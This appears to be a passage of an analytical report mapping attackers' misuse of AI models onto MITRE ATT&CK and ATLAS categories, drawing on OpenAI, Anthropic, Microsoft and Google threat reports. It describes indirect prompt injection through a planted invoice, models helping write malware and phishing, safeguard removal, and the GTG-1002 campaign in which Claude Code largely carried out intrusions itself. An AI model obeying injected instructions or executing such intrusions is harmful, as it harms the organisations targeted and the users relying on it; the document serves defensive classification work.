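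OpenAI seems to have followed its own rule, labelling requests to look up a flaw as reconnaissance and requests for help towards exploiting one as vulnerability research. It applied the second label to SweetSpecter's request for help finding ways to exploit a carmaker's systems, and to a June 2025 case in which attackers had a model summarise vulnerability reports and suggest how to exploit the flaws. The distinction is sensible, but the tables don't state it and OpenAI did not always follow it. OpenAI also applied the vulnerability research label to CyberAv3ngers' request for sample code for hiding one program inside another, which involves no vulnerability.

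Emerald Sleet itself may have received both labels. Some of the accounts in OpenAI's February 2025 case behaved like that group, and others may have been linked to a second North Korean group, but the table does not separate the two sets of accounts. Its first row, questions about vulnerabilities in various applications, is listed under reconnaissance.

The choice of label affects the totals. Four of the 12 activities that OpenAI called reconnaissance in October 2024 were questions about vulnerabilities. If OpenAI had labeled them vulnerability research, as Microsoft did with Emerald Sleet's, reconnaissance would have fallen to eight and vulnerability research would have risen from five to nine. A reader comparing the two companies' reports could therefore mistake a difference in labeling for a shift in attackers' interests.

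OpenAI also gave similar requests different labels within a single table. SweetSpecter asked for help with code to send text messages automatically, and OpenAI listed one such request under scripting and another under aided development, apparently because the second piece of code belonged to a larger program. Elsewhere, OpenAI had good reason to depart from Microsoft's wording. STORM-0817, an Iranian actor, used ChatGPT to translate the LinkedIn profiles of Pakistani security professionals into Persian. OpenAI called this reconnaissance, although Microsoft's definitions mention translation only under social engineering. The label fits ATT&CK's principle of classifying an act by its purpose, since the group was presumably reading about its targets and not yet writing to them.

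ATT&CK already had an entry for the questions about known flaws. T1588.006 covers acquiring information about vulnerabilities, whether from a public database or by other means. An analyst could have filed both Emerald Sleet's and SweetSpecter's questions under it and added T1588.007, the entry for AI, to record the use of a chatbot.

### The labels in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has no table of LLM ATT&CK categories. It is mostly about scams and influence operations, which would explain the omission. In one case, however, accounts that probably originated in China drafted emails offering paid consulting work to US officials and policy analysts, an approach OpenAI compared to recruitment by a foreign intelligence service. The social engineering label would have fitted this case at least as well as it fitted the fabricated résumés of 2025.

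OpenAI's later reports of the year moved further from the subject of Microsoft's list. Three concern influence operations: *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) in August, and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* in October. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September, is about an attempt to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, which is an attack on AI. The last tables to use the labels therefore appear to be those of October 2025. This is only weak evidence that OpenAI has given them up, because it may have had no suitable case since then. Anthropic did have suitable cases, and in June 2026 its *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped attackers' misuse of AI directly to ATT&CK's own entries.

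## 2026: new AI entries and direct mapping to ATT&CK

MITRE added AI entries to ATT&CK twice in 2026, in version 19 on 28 April and in version 20 on 13 October. Anthropic's study, published on 3 June, still used version 18, which was current while Anthropic was collecting its data.

### Version 19: asking a model and generating content

T1682, Query Public AI Services, is a Reconnaissance technique in which attackers use publicly accessible AI services to choose and study their targets. The *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, reproduces the full text. Its examples include finding people or organisations to target, learning what technology a company uses, researching business relationships that would make a pretext plausible, and gathering sensitive information for extortion. MITRE refers analysts to a separate entry, T1588.007,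 added in 2024, for gaining access to an AI tool.

Emerald Sleet's search for experts on North Korea fits T1682 easily, though Microsoft's definition of reconnaissance would have excluded it. Microsoft's definition did include questions about known software flaws, but these are not among MITRE's examples and still fit better under T1588.006. Taken literally, the word "public" in the T1682 entry also excludes an attacker who puts the same questions to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

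T1682 cites Microsoft's February 2024 report and a Google report from February 2026. Both T1682 and T1588.007 give 11 March 2024 as the date MITRE retrieved Microsoft's report, so MITRE probably copied the reference from T1588.007, the older entry. The citation is to the whole report, which includes profiles of five hacking groups as well as the list of techniques. The text of T1682 uses none of the list's nine labels.

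T1683, Generate Content, is a technique under Resource Development with two sub-techniques:

- T1683.001 covers written material, such as phishing emails, fake job advertisements, false employment documents and posts for invented personas. MITRE mentions using AI to translate text into the target's language or imitate a trusted sender's style.
- T1683.002 covers audio, images and video, including synthetic voices and faces altered during a live call.

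Neither sub-technique covers malicious code or scripts, which MITRE files under Develop Capabilities (T1587). Version 19 therefore added nothing specific to the coding help that Microsoft had found in all five groups. The T1683 entries do not cite Microsoft's report. Their sources include two Google reports, an FBI report on internet crime and a Europol paper on deepfakes.

T1683 covers content that attackers write themselves or buy from someone else, as well as content they generate with AI. An analyst who knew that a chatbot had drafted the invoice email in the earlier example could now record three steps: getting access to the chatbot (T1588.007), drafting the email (T1683.001) and sending it (T1566.001). If a person had drafted it, only the last two would apply. Every phishing email has to be drafted somehow, so recording T1683.001 is useful only when the analyst knows something about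 how the attacker produced the text.

This treatment of AI follows MITRE's usual practice. As dbugs' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) explains, MITRE classifies behaviour rather than tools, and AI makes attacks faster and cheaper without changing the underlying actions. T1682 is an exception. ATT&CK already had an entry for searching open websites, and T1682 differs mostly in that the attacker asks an AI service instead. The reason given in MITRE's description is that such a service can combine and analyse public information at scale.

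### Version 20: prompt injection enters ATT&CK

In its notes on ATT&CK version 20, MITRE lists "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" among the biggest changes. These terms appear to mean attacking AI and attacking with AI, respectively. The clearest additions are AI-focused. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study guide by Rees, marks two new techniques under Execution: Direct Prompt Injection (T1699), where the attacker types the instructions, and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), where the attacker plants them in something the model will read.

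Execution is the tactic for getting the attacker's code to run, so MITRE is treating instructions to a model much as it treats a script. Suppose the manufacturer in the earlier example had an AI assistant that read incoming invoices and could open company files. An attacker could hide instructions in the invoice, and the assistant might follow them without the employee opening anything. Analysts could then record this step as T1698, whereas the original table had no suitable entry for it. Version 19 mentioned this kind of attack only in passing, in an entry on hiding content with invisible characters.

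*MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the release, also lists exfiltrating information through AI agents, which are models that can use software and carry out tasks. The prompt injection entries do not implement Microsoft's proposal, which covered attacks that use AI, and ATLAS has had counterparts to them since October 2023.

The additions are a small part of the catalogue. By MITRE's counts, the Enterprise part grew from 222 to 227 techniques and from 475 to 479 sub-techniques between versions 19 and 20, and some of the new entries are unrelated to AI.

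### ATLAS entries on attacking with AI

ATLAS has moved in the opposite direction. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, still describe it as a catalogue of attacks that target AI. Yet the July 2026 edition has at least three entries in which the attacker uses AI and the victim need not own any:

| Entry | Created | Maturity grade | Sources |
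|---|---|---|---|
| Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) | 25 October 2023 | Demonstrated | None listed |
| Generative AI (AML.T0016.002), under Obtain Capabilities | 12 March 2025 | Realized | Six, mainly on criminal use of models and on removing their safeguards |
| Deepfake-Assisted Phishing (AML.T0052.001) | 22 April 2026 | Feasible | Fifteen, mostly reports of incidents |

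None of the three cites Microsoft's list, and the first predates it. The second is the ATLAS equivalent of T1588.007, created a year and a day later. It covers both commercial services and models that attackers run themselves, and lists deepfakes, malicious commands and phishing content among possible uses. MITRE links many ATLAS entries to their ATT&CK counterparts, including the neighbouring one for software tools, but has not linked this one to T1588.007, so software that follows those links would miss the connection.

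Of the three ATLAS maturity grades, "Realized" is for techniques seen in real attacks, and "Feasible" is the lowest. MITRE grades deepfake phishing as "Feasible", although the entry's sources include the engineering firm Arup's reported loss of $25 million to a fake video call. The grade looks like an oversight, and a reader who filtered ATLAS for real attacks would miss one of its best-documented forms of fraud.

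### The nine categories against the current entries

The matches below come from comparing definitions and are not an official mapping by Microsoft or MITRE. "Close" means an entry covers the task and mentions doing it with AI. "Partial" means an entry covers the task without mentioning AI, or covers only some of the task. "Absent" means the catalogue has no suitable entry, or only entries about attacking AI. The table leaves out T1588.007 and its ATLAS equivalent because getting access to a model comes before all nine techniques.

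| Microsoft's category | ATT&CK version 20 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Close: Query Public AI Services (T1682) | Absent |
| Scripting | Partial: Develop Capabilities (T1587) | Partial: Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) |
| Aided development | Partial: Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001) | Absent |
| Social engineering | Close: Generate Content, written (T1683.001) | Partial: Spearphishing via Social Engineering LLM (AML.T0052.000) |
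| Vulnerability research | Partial: Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) | Absent |
| Payload crafting | Partial: Develop Capabilities: Malware (T1587.001) | Partial: Generate Malicious Commands (AML.T0102) |
| Anomaly detection evasion | Partial: the Stealth tactic | Absent |
| Security feature bypass | Partial: Modify Authentication Process (T1556) | Partial: Evade AI Model (AML.T0015), where it covers deepfakes used against biometric checks |
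| Resource development | Partial: the Resource Development tactic | Absent |

ATT&CK fits Microsoft's list better than ATLAS does. Its two close matches were both added in version 19, more than two years after Microsoft proposed the list. Most of the partial matches become usable if the analyst adds T1588.007 to show that the attacker used a model.

The matches for evasion and security feature bypass are weaker. ATT&CK's entries describe what an attacker does to a victim's systems, whereas Microsoft's categories describe getting advice on how to do it, which the attacker may never act on. Resource development is an imperfect match for a different reason, because Microsoft's category includes operational planning and the ATT&CK tactic is about acquiring or building resources.

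Microsoft's "LLM-aided development" and "LLM-optimized payload crafting" categories map to the same ATT&CK entry. Merging them loses little because the boundary was unclear from the start.

### Anthropic's 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. For each account, they summarised what the user had done with Claude, extracted the behaviours from the summary and matched them to ATT&CK version 18. This gave 13,873 observations across 482 entries and all 14 tactics.

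| Behaviour | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any Defense Evasion technique | 84.4% |
| Develop Capabilities (T1587) | 69% |
| Obfuscated Files or Information (T1027) | 64.7% |
| Data from Local System (T1005) | 55.9% |
| Impair Defenses (T1562) | 54.9% |
| Lateral Movement, spreading from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Almost all of the 574 accounts under Develop Capabilities were developing malware. Microsoft had not tied its aided development category to any of its five groups in 2024, but the corresponding behaviour was the most common in Anthropic's data. This does not show that attackers' interests changed to the same degree, because Microsoft profiled only five groups, while Anthropic counted hundreds of accounts, 80% of which had used Claude Code, its programming tool.

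Anthropic did not need to label which observations involved AI because every account in the study was using Claude. Anyone combining its data with reports from victims, where AI use is often unknown, would have to add a label such as T1588.007.

Anthropic selected the 832 accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because it had enough detail to map their behaviour, so they are not a random sample of misuse. This weakens the study's finding that all 13,873 observations fitted an ATT&CK category. The researchers also extracted the kinds of behaviour that ATT&CK describes, so a near-perfect fit was likely.

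These figures also make it hard to tell requests from actions. In ordinary ATT&CK use, T1005 means that an attacker gathered files from a victim's machine. A user who asks for malware that would gather files has not yet gathered any. T1005 appears in 55.9% of accounts and lateral movement in only 6.5%, so many of the T1005 observations probably concern code for later use. Microsoft's wording had faults, but it made clear that the attacker was getting help.

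A smaller problem is that anyone repeating the study with the current catalogue would have to convert the old results first. In version 19, MITRE split Defense Evasion, the study's largest tactic, into Stealth and Defense Impairment. The technique Impair Defenses does not appear under either new tactic, and a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), covers much of the same activity.

### GTG-1002 and the missing IDs

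Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK does not capture why the most dangerous users of AI are dangerous. Their main example is GTG-1002, the group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It had connected Claude Code to existing security-testing tools, and the model ran commands, interpreted the results and chose the next step, largely without human involvement.

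Anthropic scored each user's risk from 0 to 100 by adding up the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the harm requested, and the observed or potential impact. GTG-1002 scored 100, but its behaviour mapped to 30 techniques across 13 tactics, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users, and several low-risk users had more than 30. The median was 16. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27.

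According to Anthropic, GTG-1002 stood out because an AI agent linked the techniques into one operation and made decisions as it went. ATT&CK has an ID for each step, such as logging in to another machine remotely, but according to Anthropic, it had no ID for a model choosing and carrying out the steps by itself.

The objection is fair, but the scores only weakly support it. Anthropic designed the score to include the model's contribution, so a campaign run mostly by the model was bound to score high. Anthropic also says the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. Defenders can also learn something about risk from which techniques an attacker used, though little from how many. The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts, and Anthropic found no other technique that predicted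 high scores nearly as well.

Microsoft's list would have captured less of GTG-1002 than ATT&CK did. Its categories for reconnaissance, vulnerability research and scripting would have covered some of the preparation. The appendix had no category for moving through a network or exfiltrating data, and every category treated the model as a helper with one task. The operational command label that Microsoft dropped from the appendix would have covered slightly more, but only where the model advised a human.

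MITRE has so far recorded such cases mainly as campaigns, its term for a series of intrusions with common targets and aims. Version 19, released before Anthropic published its study, includes GTG-1002's operation as campaign C0062, according to Hermes Codex, a security blog. Version 20 adds an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure. A campaign page can describe how the attackers used a model, but it gives analysts no ID for labelling the same behaviour in later cases. Anthropic said in June that it was discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK could cover these behaviours.

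A separate field for how much the model decided may be a better way to record autonomy than a new technique. Autonomy is a property of how an attacker carries out many techniques, and its degree could have varied across all 30 of the techniques GTG-1002 used. The field would also provide information that Microsoft's terms "directed" and "advised" only seemed to give.

### Microsoft and Google in 2026

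Microsoft's March 2026 report, *AI as tradecraft*, no longer uses the company's LLM-themed labels. It sorts uses of AI mainly by stage of attack, which is closer to ATT&CK's arrangement and avoids the choice between overlapping labels. But a stage is less specific than a technique, so two companies could agree that something was reconnaissance without having seen the same behaviour.

MITRE cites Google's February 2026 report in its AI entries T1682 and T1683.001, and Google's November 2025 report in T1683.002. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends*, published on 30 October 2026, covers the kind of operation that Anthropic found hard to classify. It groups attacks by the type of tool used, in this case ARTEX and similar frameworks built for security testing, in which AI agents carry out much of an intrusion.

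Autonomous operation might pass MITRE's test of distinctness, on which chatbot-drafted phishing does poorly. Google's report offers guidance specifically for intrusions that proceed at "machine-speed". If defenders do need different measures against these intrusions, there is a stronger case for giving autonomous operation its own place in ATT&CK than there was for most of Microsoft's nine categories.
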